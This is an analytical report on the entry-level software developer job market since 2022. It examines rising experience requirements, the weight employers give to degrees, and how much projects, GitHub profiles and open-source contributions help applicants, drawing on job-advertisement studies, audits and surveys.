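The rise of 0.34 years in the average requirement, from 5.3 to 5.64, is about four months, but employers ask for whole years. The same increase would result if about a third of advertisements asked for one more year and the rest stayed the same. Suppose that out of 1,000 advertisements, 100 ask for one year of paid experience, 100 for two years and 800 for more. An applicant with one year meets the requirement in 100 of them. If 34% of advertisements at every level add a year, that falls to 66. An applicant with two years goes from 200 to 166, and one with fifteen years is probably unaffected. The increase therefore does most harm to people who only just met the old requirements, and it comes on top of the large fall in the number of advertisements.

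### Which skills junior advertisements mention

Westby and colleagues conclude that the remaining junior jobs have shifted towards problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and away from specialised AI skills. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence on years of experience.

For each of the 100 most common skills, one study calculated the share of advertisements mentioning it that were for junior roles. It fitted a straight line to the 13 months up to October 2022, extended the line to November 2023, and compared the predicted share with the actual one. Interpersonal communication exceeded its prediction by the most, 20.85 percentage points. But its junior share had been falling before ChatGPT, and the extended line had reached zero. A share of zero would mean that no junior advertisement mentioned communication, which was implausible, so the gap is mostly due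 to a poor forecast. The next largest increase over prediction was 3.6 points, for problem solving.

The forecast lines also explain the apparent fall in AI skills. In November 2023, junior advertisements made up 16.7% of the advertisements that mentioned problem solving and 16.8% of those that mentioned machine learning. Yet problem solving ranks second of the 100 skills and machine learning ranks 99th, because the line for machine learning had been rising steeply and predicted 33.5%.

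(The caption on these results describes them as the share of junior advertisements that ask for each skill, which is a different quantity. The appendix gives the definition used here.)

The number of junior advertisements that asked for at least one AI skill fell from 1,915 in October 2022 to 1,029 in October 2024. That is a fall of 46%, but the paper reports 86.1% because it divides the loss of 886 by the later number instead of the earlier one. The same mistake affects the reported fall for seniors, which should be 9.3%, not 10.3%.

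The corrected figures still show that junior AI jobs declined far more than senior ones. They don't show whether knowing about AI helps a junior, which would require a comparison with junior advertisements that didn't mention AI over the same two years. If those fell by 60%, AI skills would have offered some protection. The listed skills, such as PyTorch, a toolkit for training models, are also mostly for building AI systems. They don't include using a coding agent well.

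### A smaller share and a smaller number

*Computer Science Still Matters*, a more recent report, covers the period up to early 2026. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research organisation, wrote it with Girls Who Code, a non-profit that runs programming courses for girls. According to Girls Who Code, the report draws on tens of millions of job advertisements, the career histories of women with computer science degrees, and focus groups. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut*, gives its main results. In early 2022, 19.3% of developer advertisements wanted no more than two years of experience and 10.7% wanted at least ten. By early 2026 the figures were 14.1% and 15.9%.

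The share of advertisements for beginners fell from 19.3% to 14.1%, a drop of 27%. News coverage has also described this as a 27% drop in the number of advertisements for beginners, which would be true only if the total number of advertisements had stayed the same since 2022. If the total had halved, the number for beginners would have fallen by 64%, and if the total had grown by 37%, the number for beginners would not have changed. According to the report, the number of entry-level advertisements has fallen by nearly 30% since ChatGPT's release. That figure is close to 27% largely by coincidence, since the two measure different things over different periods.

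Most of the change in shares seems to have happened by early 2023, by which time advertisements for people with ten or more years of experience had overtaken those for beginners. The two shares added up to 30% in both 2022 and 2026. If they also did when they crossed, each was then about 15%, and the beginners' share had fallen by about 4.3 points within a year, out of a total fall of 5.2, mostly before ChatGPT could have made any difference. The gap has kept widening since, but slowly.

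Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the report, told Lichtenberg there is "definitely some truth" to the claim that companies over-hired in 2021 and 2022, but said over-hiring can't explain the size of the decline or why it also affects jobs such as paralegal and marketing assistant. Girls Who Code has an interest in concluding that computer science is still worth studying, but it has no obvious reason to exaggerate how few beginners' jobs there are. Lightcast was formerly called Burning Glass Technologies, so the report and the Northeastern study may also rely on many of the same advertisements.

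Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025) uses data from the job site Indeed on American technology jobs, including IT support and mathematics. Among advertisements that mentioned experience, the share open to people with a year or less barely changed, from 17% in mid-2022 to 18% in mid-2025. Over the same period, the share that asked for two to four years fell from 46% to 40%, and the share that asked for five or more rose from 37% to 42%.

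On this evidence, the share of advertisements open to people looking for their second job shrank, while beginners kept their share. But the whole market had shrunk by more than half, so the number of advertisements open to beginners roughly halved too. Indeed Hiring Lab points out that when junior staff can't move up to another company, they don't free up the entry-level posts that beginners would otherwise fill. Someone with two years of experience who can't find a better job may also apply for a beginner's one, and will usually look stronger than a self-taught applicant who has never had a programming job.

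All of these shares depend on which advertisements mention experience. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, reports in *Experience and Education Requirements in Job Postings Decline* that the share of Indeed advertisements stating a number of years of experience, across all American occupations, fell from 40% in April 2022 to about 30% in April 2024. If the employers who dropped the requirement were mainly those that had asked for very little, the advertisements that still stated one would look more demanding even though employers as a whole had relaxed their requirements.

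### Employers ask for more when applicants are plentiful

Employers were raising experience requirements long before AI could write code. Much of the evidence comes from Alicia Modestino, who also worked on the 2026 study. *Upskilling*, which she wrote with Shoag and Ballance, covers 36.2 million American advertisements from 2007, 2010 and 2012, the years around the financial crisis. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one percentage point, the share of advertisements asking for at least four years of experience rose by 0.84 points. The rise was still about 0.48 points for the same job title at the same company in the same state.

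Something else, such as new technology, could raise both unemployment and job requirements. To rule this out, researchers used the return of American troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which added 200,000 to 300,000 veterans to the workforce each year for reasons unrelated to what employers wanted. Requirements rose more in the states and occupations that received more veterans, so having more applicants was enough to make employers ask for more. The researchers estimate that the larger supply of applicants accounts for 18% to 25% of the increase in requirements between 2007 and 2010.

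Employers also relaxed their experience requirements during the recovery from 2010 to 2014. In *Downskilling*, Modestino, Shoag and Ballance (2016) found that each one-percentage-point fall in local unemployment went with a fall of about 0.23 percentage points in the share of advertisements asking for five or more years of experience.

If a slump makes employers pickier, it affects juniors more than seniors, and a study that uses senior advertisements as a comparison group would count the difference as an effect of ChatGPT. The comparison removes only effects that are equal for both groups. The share of developer advertisements that asked for four or more years of experience rose by 1.3 points in the year to October 2023. By the estimate in *Upskilling*, a rise of about 1.5 points in unemployment would be enough to cause that increase. National unemployment rose by much less, but the market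 for developers weakened far more than the national one. The estimate covers all occupations, so it is only a rough guide to software.

Indeed Hiring Lab has some evidence that a weak market doesn't always push experience requirements up. Advertisements for technology jobs began to fall in mid-2022, but their requirements started rising only in early 2023. The market for marketing, administrative and human resources jobs was also weak, but their requirements fell. Outside technology, the share of advertisements asking for five or more years of experience dropped from 16% to 11%. Technology may differ because of AI, or because its slump was deeper and left more experienced people looking for work. The delay before requirements rose fits both explanations, since even without AI, employers would take time to notice that better applicants were available.

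Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, calls the trend "experience creep". In an interview for *How AI and 'experience creep' are making it harder for new graduates* (Zillman, 2026), she attributed it partly to an employer's market. She was less sure about AI, which could reduce hiring because it can do some entry-level work and because companies that invest heavily in it may have less money left for staff. She finds these two effects hard to separate.

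Experience requirements should ease when hiring picks up if they rose because applicants were plentiful, but they may not if AI has changed what employers need from juniors. *No Longer Qualified?* (Modestino, Burke and colleagues, 2023) reports that about a third of the last big increase, in degree requirements, was temporary and as much as two-thirds lasted into the early recovery. That increase was also more persistent in occupations where employers had started asking for new software skills. A beginner who waits for the market to recover may therefore find that only part of the increase in experience requirements goes away.

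### Do employers hold applicants to the stated years?

Job advertisements describe what employers would like before they have seen any applicants. None of these studies tracks who got the advertised jobs, so they can't show how often employers hire people with less experience than they asked for. Westby and colleagues acknowledge this and describe advertisements as evidence of hiring standards, not of actual hires.

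Researchers have also debated whether employers mean it when they ask for a degree. *No Longer Qualified?* cites Peter Cappelli's view that degree requirements often aren't enforced and only describe the overqualified people already doing the job. But its own results show that people without a degree were less likely to find work in occupations where degree requirements had risen and stayed high, so at least some employers enforced them. Years of experience may be more negotiable than a degree, since someone with two and a half years nearly meets a three-year requirement, and degrees have no real equivalent.

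Employers are probably more flexible about required experience when few qualified people apply. A company that asks for three years and gets four applicants, none of whom has them, must choose between hiring a weaker candidate and leaving the job unfilled, while a company with 300 applicants can reject everyone below three years and still have plenty left. Employers are therefore likely to enforce the stated years most strictly in a market like the one developers have faced since 2022. Payroll data support this, because employment of young developers would not have fallen if companies had raised the requirements on paper but kept hiring the same people.

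Applicants who are slightly short of paid experience can therefore reasonably apply, though their odds are lower than in 2021. But a recruiter who filters on years of employment will see zero for someone with three years of personal projects and no paid work. For that person, the advertisements that don't state a number of years may be the most promising. They make up about a third of developer advertisements, and in every month the researchers' model classified more than half of them as closer to junior jobs than senior ones. The model was wrong about a quarter of the time, and employers that don't state a number can still prefer experienced applicants.

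## Does the lack of a degree still count against applicants?

Many job advertisements ask for a degree as well as years of paid work, and a self-taught programmer may have neither. An employer that drops the degree requirement lets more people apply, but it may keep hiring graduates. A non-graduate who is hired may still earn less than a graduate or find the next job harder to get. Researchers can read millions of advertisements, so they know a good deal about what employers ask for, but much less about whom employers hire, and least about how non-graduates do afterwards.

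### What happened when employers dropped the requirement

In the years around the pandemic, American employers were short of workers, and many announced that they would hire for skills instead of degrees. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a joint study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, examines whether they did.

The researchers started with 316 million online job advertisements and followed each *role*, meaning one occupation at one employer, from year to year. Large employers had about 770,000 roles, and 47% of these asked for a bachelor's degree or more in their first year of data. Between 2014 and 2023, about 27,000 roles dropped the requirement, which is 3.5% of all roles and roughly 7% of those that started with one.

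They then used a database of 65 million career histories to see who had taken these jobs. They had hiring data for 11,332 roles from at least a year before and a year after employers dropped the degree requirement, and compared these with similar roles at similar employers. After the change, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

The effect on the whole labour market is far smaller, because few roles changed. American employers make about 77 million hires a year. If 3.6% of those are in roles that dropped the requirement, and 3.5% of the people hired into them are additional non-graduates, the total is

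$$77{,}000{,}000\times 0.036\times 0.035\approx 97{,}000$$

or about one hire in 800. This applies results from large employers to everyone else, so it is only a rough figure.

Employers varied widely around this average. At 37% of them, the share of non-graduates among new hires rose by about 18 percentage points, judging by the researchers' own comparisons. Another 45% changed their advertisements but not their hiring, and many of these ended up with a higher share of graduates than before. The remaining 18% hired more non-graduates for a while and then went back to their old pattern.

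Technology companies were overrepresented among those that changed only their advertisements, a group that included Amazon and Oracle. Apple and Yelp were among those that also changed their hiring. The companies that changed only their advertisements had already been hiring a somewhat larger share of non-graduates, so some of them may have been describing what they already did.

Sigelman and colleagues point out that a hiring manager compares applicants with one another, not with the text of the advertisement. Removing the degree requirement from the advertisement probably brings in more résumés, but it gives the recruiter no new way of telling who can program. A recruiter with 300 résumés and a minute for each can still look for a degree, which is one of the quickest things to check.

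### Programming jobs, and the market since 2023

For programming jobs, Sigelman and colleagues give only the share of advertisements that still asked for a degree, which was 52% for web developers and 40% for computer programmers. They list both among the occupations that could most easily drop the requirement, because many people already in them have no degree. If every employer still asking for a degree in these two occupations stopped doing so, about 65,000 jobs a year would open to non-graduates. But if hiring then changed by the average 3.5 percentage points, only about 2,300 of those jobs would go to non-graduates who would not otherwise have got them.

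These figures come from a time when developers were harder to find than they are now. Employers relaxed their requirements when they couldn't find enough people, and the number of roles dropping a degree requirement each year had already passed its peak in 2022. After the 2008 financial crisis, employers in general raised their degree requirements when applicants were plentiful and relaxed them only partly in the recovery, so software companies probably haven't become more open to non-graduates since 2023 than they were during the shortage.

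An experiment that includes software jobs may show how much the wording of an advertisement matters. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, a company randomly shows job seekers one of three versions of its entry-level advertisements. One requires a degree, one doesn't mention education, and one welcomes people who developed their skills in other ways. The plan was to email about 10,000 job seekers and compare how many in each group applied. About 500 recruiters would then rate applicants, and some would see the same applicants under differently worded advertisements, to test whether asking for a degree makes recruiters think less of applicants without one. The registry has listed the experiment as completed since June 2026 but doesn't give results.

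### Do AI-related jobs ask for degrees less often?

Employers might care less about degrees in fields where universities have not caught up with the work. In *Skills or Degree?*, Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany (2023) looked for this pattern in AI-related jobs. The updated version of their paper covers about 11 million British job advertisements from January 2018 to June 2024. They counted an advertisement as AI-related if it mentioned at least one of 157 skills. Most are skills for building AI systems, such as PyTorch, but the list also includes "sorting algorithm", which most beginners learn in their first few months.

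The share of AI-related advertisements that asked for formal education fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023. Over the whole period, about 33% asked for it, compared with 12% of ordinary advertisements. AI-related advertisements also listed 15 or 16 skills each, about three times the average. Someone without a degree can therefore apply for a slightly larger share of these jobs than in 2018, provided they have most of the skills listed.

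The paper's better-known result is about pay. The researchers fitted a model of the form

$$\ln(\text{pay})=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{AI skill}+\beta_2\,\text{degree}+\beta_3\,\text{experience}+\text{controls}$$

to the 899,160 advertisements that had all the information it needed, about 8% of the total. The estimate for mentioning an AI skill is 0.23, compared with 0.08 for a bachelor's degree, 0.13 for a master's and 0.33 for a doctorate. Bone and colleagues read these as percentages. Since the model uses the logarithm of pay, the exact figure for an AI skill is about 26% ($e^{0.23}\approx 1.26$), and for a doctorate about 39%.

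Advertisements that mention an AI skill offer a lot more money than those that ask for a bachelor's degree, other things being roughly equal. The model takes account of industry but sorts occupations into only nine broad groups, and the British classification puts software developers in the same group as teachers and nurses. Part of the premium for AI skills may therefore be the difference in pay between developers and other professionals in the same industry. Comparing programming jobs that mention AI with those that don't might show a much smaller premium.

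Among the AI-related advertisements, those asking for a bachelor's degree offered no higher pay than those that didn't. But when Bone and colleagues accounted for the years of experience requested, they found a small pay premium for higher degrees. Many of the well-paid AI jobs that don't mention a degree are probably for experienced people, whose employers see no need to ask what they studied, so the lack of a degree requirement would be of little use to a beginner.

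The advertised salary also doesn't show who took the job. An employer may leave out the degree requirement for a machine learning post because every serious applicant has a degree anyway.

### Sending out résumés that differ only in the degree

Experiments can measure more directly what employers do. In a *résumé audit*, researchers invent applicants, send their résumés to real vacancies and count the replies. Because they assign the degree at random, any consistent difference in replies must come from the degree rather than from other traits of the people who hold one.

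Some of these experiments test which kind of degree employers prefer. For *The Value of Postsecondary Credentials in the Labor Market* (2016), Deming, Yuchtman and colleagues sent applications for business and health jobs. Applicants with a business degree from a for-profit online college were 22% less likely to get a reply than those with one from a public university that admits most applicants. *How do online degrees affect labor market prospects?* (2020) used 1,891 applications from invented recent graduates. Those with a traditional degree got nearly twice as many replies as those with an online one. Both results suggest that employers consider where a degree comes from as well as whether the applicant has one. This matters to a self-taught developer considering an online degree to get past a filter, though neither result is specifically about programming.

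The most recent audit compares a two-year degree with a four-year one. Acton, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Value of Community College Bachelor’s Degrees*, sent 4,698 résumés to 1,570 vacancies for nursery staff and other early childhood educators in two American cities. Each applicant had an associate degree, a bachelor's from a community college or a bachelor's from a traditional university. More than a fifth of applicants got an interview request, and the rate was about the same for all three degrees.

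The job market in early childhood education is nearly the opposite of the one in software development. Wages are low, staff turnover is high, employers struggle to fill posts, and most of the advertisements didn't require a bachelor's degree. Acton and colleagues suggest that some employers may have preferred the applicants with a traditional bachelor's but doubted that they would accept the job or stay in it. So the result shows that a degree can count for little at the interview stage when employers are short of people, but not what happens when a company has several hundred applicants to choose from. The researchers launched a much larger audit in summer 2026, with about 50,000 applications planned across more fields.

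*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports the experiment that does cover software engineers. In August and September 2025, the researchers used an online survey platform to recruit 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States. Each participant saw 10 to 15 pairs of made-up résumés for a job as an office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer, and picked one candidate from each pair to interview. In some pairs, one candidate had less education, such as an associate degree rather than a bachelor's. The researchers randomly varied whether that candidate listed AI skills and whether the candidate had a certificate for them.

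For software engineers with less education, simply listing AI skills multiplied the odds of being picked by about 2.4 ($e^{0.86}$). For example, that would raise a candidate's chance of beating a better-educated rival from one in three to 54%. Stephany and colleagues conclude that AI skills partly or fully make up for lower education, depending on the occupation.

But the better-educated candidate in these pairs had no AI skills. The experiment therefore shows that recruiters will accept less education in exchange for AI skills, but not that they ignore education when both candidates have those skills. The Associated Press' *Computer science grads focus on AI skills in choppy job market* (2026) reports that universities are expanding their training in AI tools, so many graduates will have the skills too, and if every applicant lists them, graduates will have the advantage again.

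The candidates were also not beginners. The younger office assistants had three to five years of relevant experience, and the researchers gave the software engineers similar profiles. A recruiter may overlook a missing bachelor's degree when comparing two people with several years of paid work, but be much less willing to do so when an applicant has no job history either. The recruiters also faced no consequences for a bad choice, because the candidates were invented. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute paid for the study, and Microsoft benefits if people believe that AI skills get them jobs.

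Lacking a degree almost certainly still counts against applicants, since about half of web developer advertisements ask for one and some employers enforce the requirement. How much it hurts a beginner is a guess, because no experiment covered here sent real employers two otherwise equal applications for a junior programming job, one with a degree and one without.

### How non-graduates do once they have the job

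Sigelman and colleagues found that workers without a degree who did move into a role that used to require one earned about 25% more than before, a raise of over $12,400 a year. At the employers whose hiring had actually changed, 58% of non-graduates in such roles were still there two years later, compared with 48% of their graduate colleagues.

The pay figure compares people's pay with what they earned in their previous jobs, not with the pay of graduates doing the same work, and people who change jobs often get a raise whatever their education. The researchers estimated pay from salary websites and advertisements. A 25% raise of $12,400 implies a previous salary of around $50,000 and a new one of around $62,000, which is well under half the average pay of an American software developer, so most of these people were evidently not developers.

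The retention figure can also be read in two ways. Employers save money when staff stay, which is a real argument for hiring people without degrees. But non-graduates may stay, even at a lower salary than they could otherwise earn, because most other employers would filter out their résumés. In that case, their loyalty is partly a result of the penalty.

Sigelman and colleagues don't break these results down by years of experience or report them separately for developers. Those breakdowns would help show whether a missing degree matters less with time. Even a good survey of developers' pay would have trouble answering that question, because it would leave out non-graduates who weren't hired as developers.

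Suppose 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates want to be developers and are equally good on average. In each group 20 are strong, 40 are adequate and 40 are weak. Employers know this in general but can't easily tell who is who, and they are more cautious about people without degrees. They end up hiring the strong and adequate graduates, 60 in all, but only the 20 strong non-graduates, who are good enough to get noticed anyway. If strong developers earn $140,000 and adequate ones $110,000, the average graduate developer earns

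$$\frac{20\times 140{,}000+40\times 110{,}000}{60}=\$120{,}000$$

and the average non-graduate developer earns $140,000. A pay survey would find that developers without degrees earn $20,000 more. A young person who read this as a reason to skip university would have missed that their chance of becoming a developer had fallen from 60% to 20%.

Real employers don't sort people this neatly, and the penalty for lacking a degree could also appear as lower pay for the same work, which would shift the comparison in the opposite direction. A survey could therefore find equal pay whether the barrier to being hired is large or absent.

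Comparing people with the same years of experience doesn't remove the problem. A survey might find, for example, that non-graduates earn 15% less than graduates in their first two years as developers but the same as them after ten. Employers may stop caring about degrees once they can see how somebody works, as Spence's idea of a signal would predict. Or the low-paid non-graduates may have left for other occupations, so that only the successful ones remained to answer the survey in year ten. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow people from before their first application and keep counting those who never got a job or gave up.

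The current pay of a ten-year veteran without a degree is also a poor guide for a beginner, because that person was looking for a first job in 2016, when far fewer people were competing for junior posts.

### What a computing degree now secures

A computer science degree has become less of a guarantee of a job. *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* (Ngo, 2026) reports Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures showing that 7.0% of recent computer science graduates were unemployed, the fifth highest rate among 73 subjects. The rate was 7.8% for computer engineering, 5.6% for recent graduates in all subjects and 4.2% for all adults. Recent graduates are people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. The bank's *The Labor Market for Recent College Graduates* updates the figures by subject only once a year, and these use census data from 2024.

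In September 2026 the Associated Press made its own estimate of about 7.1% for computer science and computer engineering combined. It attributes part of this to the huge number of students who chose these subjects during the coding boom. A degree helps applicants stand out less when many more people hold it, even if employers want developers as much as ever. Universities told the AP that most graduates eventually find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI rather than at technology giants.

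The unemployment rate for recent graduates in a single subject is imprecise. EIG's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading* looked at the previous year's figures, which gave 6.1% for computer science and 7.5% for computer engineering. The census survey is large, but few of its respondents are in their mid-twenties with one particular degree, so the true rate for computer engineering could have been anywhere from 4% to 11%. The range for computer science should be narrower because more people study it, but the ranking of subjects and the rise in the computer science rate from 6.1% to 7.0% are still less certain than the headlines suggest.

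The evidence for the broader trend is stronger because EIG combined six computing subjects to get a larger sample. Unemployment among these graduates rose from just under 4% in 2022 to just under 6% in 2023. Yet 90% of them had a job in 2023, a higher share than at any time in the decade before the pandemic. Both can be true because the unemployment rate excludes people who are neither working nor looking for work. Neither measure shows whether the job involved computing, so a computer science graduate who works in a shop counts as employed in both.

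The New York Fed calls graduates *underemployed* if they work in an occupation that doesn't usually require a degree. In the third quarter of 2026, 42.5% of recent graduates in all subjects were underemployed, even though their unemployment rate had fallen to 5.2%, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). Some graduates take such jobs to gain experience before they move on, so those who are underemployed are not always badly off.

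In the 1990s and early 2000s, recent graduates had lower unemployment than workers in general (Conversable Economist, *The job market for recent college graduates*, 2026). They now have higher unemployment, but this doesn't show that people without degrees have caught up with them. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years and found that the rate for recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without a degree. This held when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking, which raised graduates' unemployment by nearly two points. Their data cover all occupations and come from the same monthly household survey that is too small to track young developers, so a change confined to programming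 would not show up.

The 7% figure weakens the case for spending four years and a lot of money on a computing degree purely to get a job, but it can also mean that lacking a degree becomes a bigger disadvantage. Unemployed computer science graduates apply for the same junior posts as self-taught applicants, so a recruiter who would once have had to consider people without degrees can now fill the interview list with graduates.

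### Does experience protect people without a degree?

Payroll data seem to cast doubt on the idea that a missing degree matters less after a few years of paid work, when employers can judge applicants by their job history. In occupations with few graduates, the AI gap reaches workers up to the age of 30. Across all occupations, the gap for 26- to 30-year-olds was only 4.8 percentage points, about a quarter of the gap for 22- to 25-year-olds, and its margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that for workers without degrees, "experience may serve as less of a buffer".

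That could be so if these jobs teach mostly routine tasks. A receptionist or office clerk who started at 18 may have ten years of experience by 28, but if AI can now do much of the work, that experience may not be worth much to the next employer. Or people may enter these jobs at all ages, so that many 28-year-olds in them are beginners. The data record age but not years in the occupation, so both explanations would produce the same pattern.

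Neither explanation applies easily to programmers, because the economists grouped workers by the share of graduates in their occupation in 2017, not by whether each worker had a degree. A graduate who works as a receptionist is in the low-degree group, and a developer who left school at 18 is almost certainly in the high-degree group, along with other developers.

A 29-year-old self-taught developer with five years of paid work therefore has the same occupation as graduate developers but the same level of education as many receptionists. The payroll study can't show whether occupation or education matters more when a company decides whom to hire. Employment has held up much better among developers over 30 than among younger ones, but those figures don't separate developers with degrees from those without.

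## Do employers value projects and skills gained outside school and work?

Developers without a degree have to persuade employers in other ways. Some have a job history, but others have only evidence from outside paid work, such as personal projects, open-source contributions or certificates from online courses. Many employers say they value such evidence, but their hiring may not match what they say, as was often the case when they dropped degree requirements. Hiring behavior is harder to study than stated preferences because researchers need to know who got a job or what it paid.

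### What engineering leaders say

The most quoted recent figures come from *What Do Tech Companies Want From New Hires?* (2025) by CodePath, a non-profit that trains people for technology jobs. In August and September 2025, CodePath surveyed 222 engineering leaders involved in hiring, a quarter of them at companies with over 5,000 staff. They picked the three signals they found most useful for judging whether an early-career engineer was ready for a job.

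| Signal | Share naming it |
|---|---|
| Technical interview | 54% |
| Behavioural interview | 48% |
| Side projects or portfolio | 38% |
| Internship | 35% |
| Public code, for example on GitHub | 34% |
| Type of degree or academic focus | 23% |
| Prestige of the school | 17% |
| Credential programmes | 4% |

Fore (2025), in *Want a job in AI-era tech?*, reported the survey for Fortune in December 2025 with the headline advice to "forget prestigious degrees". The survey answers don't support advice that strong, partly because the degree option was about the *type* of degree. A company that requires a degree but accepts any subject could leave that option out and still reject everyone without one.

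Engineering leaders also tend to see applicants late in the process. If a recruiter has already removed people without degrees, the leaders are choosing among graduates, and a degree is little help in deciding between them. Their answers may therefore be honest without showing how applicants get onto the shortlist.

The list also splits similar answers. Side projects and public code overlap, so between 38% and 72% of respondents named at least one of them. Likewise, between 23% and 40% named the type of degree or the school. The lead for projects and code over degree and school could therefore be very large or nonexistent. With 222 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six points, so projects, internships and public code are effectively tied. In its description of its method, CodePath doesn't explain how it chose the respondents.

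CodePath trains people, so it benefits from the idea that skills matter more than pedigree. But it gains little from reporting that only 4% of employers care much about credential programmes, which makes that figure more believable.

The answers about missing skills may be more useful to someone deciding what to build. More than half of the leaders saw gaps in writing clean, maintainable code (57%) and in finding and fixing bugs (53%), and about two-thirds rated these skills very or extremely important. A project that other people use, with two years of bug reports and fixes, is much better evidence of these skills than a small application written in a weekend and never touched again. One leader also said that the company now expected entry-level staff to have skills similar to those of someone with at least two years of experience, so a beginner's projects may be compared with other applicants'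 work experience.

### What recruiters look at on GitHub

GitHub is the largest site for storing and sharing code. Each user's profile shows their public projects and a calendar of their contributions, which are mostly changes to code. In 2013, Marlow and Dabbish interviewed managers and developers who had used GitHub when hiring or applying for jobs. According to *A Lot of Talk and a Badge* (2023), a paper on GitHub's achievement badges, the interviewees found these profiles more reliable and easier to verify than a list of skills.

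But employers favoured traces of activity that were reliable and took little effort to check, according to the published version of the badges paper (Calefato et al., 2024). In most cases they looked at summary totals without opening the contributions themselves, even though they considered the style of the work important. Totals don't show whether a contribution was a difficult fix or a corrected spelling mistake, and they are the easiest part of a profile to inflate.

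Many applications probably never get past the keyword search. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (2025) mentions GitMeter, a tool that follows the GitHub links in résumés and analyses the code behind them, but as a future direction, not normal practice. Recruiters interviewed for *Investigating the Online Recruitment and Selection Journey of Novice Software Engineers* (2024) gave beginners advice that was largely about presentation. They recommended a short "About" section and a headline with key skills on LinkedIn, and one warned against filling a GitHub profile with graphics and animations.

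### When GitHub revealed people's work for their employers

The best evidence that employers act on GitHub profiles comes from a change GitHub made on 19 May 2016. Before then, the calendar on a profile counted only contributions to public projects. The change let users add the number of their private contributions without revealing the code. Private contributions were mostly work for an employer, so people who had been very productive at work could then show this to other companies.

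Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi (2024), in *Big Data and Bigger Firms*, linked the GitHub records of about 300,000 American employees to their job histories. They compared people with many private contributions to people with few, before and after the change. People whose private contributions were one standard deviation above the average became 5.7% more likely to move to a company with over 1,000 staff.

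That is a small change in absolute terms. About 7% of the sample changed jobs each quarter, and 40% of those moves were to large companies, so the chance of moving to a large company rose from roughly 2.8% to 3.0% a quarter. But there is good evidence that the new information caused the increase. The two groups had followed the same trend for the previous two years, and people with many *public* contributions, which had always been visible, saw no similar change.

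The effect was larger for people with less experience, less schooling or no degree from a highly ranked university, so visible work seems to help people whose résumés look weakest the most. It was also larger at companies whose human resources staff used GitHub, presumably because the staff knew how to read a profile.

This finding is less encouraging for self-taught developers than it looks, because the employers were responding to paid work. The people in the sample had nine years of experience on average, and "less experience" meant under about seven years. The economists also left out anyone who was still studying after the change. Employers learned that someone had done a lot of work that another company had accepted, a record that a beginner with only personal projects doesn't have.

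### Open-source rank and higher pay

Open-source contributions come closer to evidence from unpaid work. The best-known research on their value concerns the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects include a widely used web server. Apache ranks its contributors, and only those ranked *committer* or higher can directly change the shared code. Existing members nominate people for committer after a period of significant and consistent work.

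Hann, Roberts and colleagues (2002), in *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects*, surveyed Apache contributors and matched their answers to project records. Their final sample was 137 contributors with American income. They compared pay in 2000 with each person's rank and number of accepted changes in 1999, accounting for education, experience and type of employer. Contributors ranked committer or above earned about 29% more than the rest. The number of accepted changes had no detectable link with pay.

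The Apache result fits signalling better than learning as the reason open-source work raises pay. If learning were the reason, people who contributed more should earn more. If signalling were the reason, rank should matter, because it shows employers that experienced programmers have watched someone work and trust them. Rank is also quick to check, while reading 170 changes to a web server takes days.

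The sample is too small to settle the question, though. Of the 137 people, 93 started contributing in 2000 or later, so at most 44 could have held a rank in 1999. The number of changes is a crude measure of learning, since someone can learn more from one hard change than from twenty easy ones. The results may also reflect the dot-com boom, which was at its height in 2000.

A later study, *All Are Not Equal* (Hann, Roberts and Slaughter, 2013), followed contributors to three Apache projects over six years and linked higher rank in the projects to pay up to 18% higher. Contributors who managed an open-source project earned still more if their paid job was in IT management. Six years of data are stronger evidence than a comparison of one year's pay, so this lower figure is probably more accurate.

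### Why contributors earn more anyway

Even 18% is likely to be more than the rank itself is worth, because contributors were different from other developers to begin with. Suppose there are 100 strong developers who earn $130,000 and 100 average ones who earn $100,000. Employers pay for skill alone and never look at open-source work. Contributing appeals more to the strong, so 30 of them do it, compared with 10 of the others. The average contributor then earns

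$$\frac{30\times 130{,}000+10\times 100{,}000}{40}=\$122{,}500$$

and the average non-contributor earns about $113,100. Contributors are 8% better paid, although contributing has done nothing for anyone's pay. Apache's committers have passed a much harder test than this, so the gap should be larger for them. Controlling for education and years of experience removes some of the difference, but two people with the same degree and the same ten years of work can still be very different programmers.

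The job could also lead to the higher rank. Developers write a good deal of open-source code on their employers' time, so someone may become a committer through a well-paid job at a company that depends on Apache.

A beginner can't easily copy the committers either. Most Apache contributors dealt with the project only once. A beginner's first few accepted fixes are closer to a count of changes, which had no link with pay, than to committer rank. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) points out that programmers don't judge each other purely on code. Other researchers have found that project maintainers accept changes at different rates depending on the author's apparent gender, and that they favour authors from their own country.

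Open-source work may not be much of a replacement for a degree. Orman (2011), in *Giving It Away for Free?*, tested whether developers use it instead of a college education or to strengthen the signal from one, and found that the two are complements, not substitutes. Good open-source contributions then make a graduate a more convincing applicant, but that doesn't help somebody who has only the contributions. This doesn't quite contradict the GitHub result about people with less schooling, because that result concerned proof of paid work.

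Developers evidently believe that public code helps them get jobs. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck (2024), in *Career Concerns As Public Good*, studied about 22,900 GitHub users who relocated, around a third of whom changed jobs at the same time. While job hunting, those who moved for a job were about 12% more active in open source than those who moved for other reasons. People who joined the largest technology companies showed no such increase.

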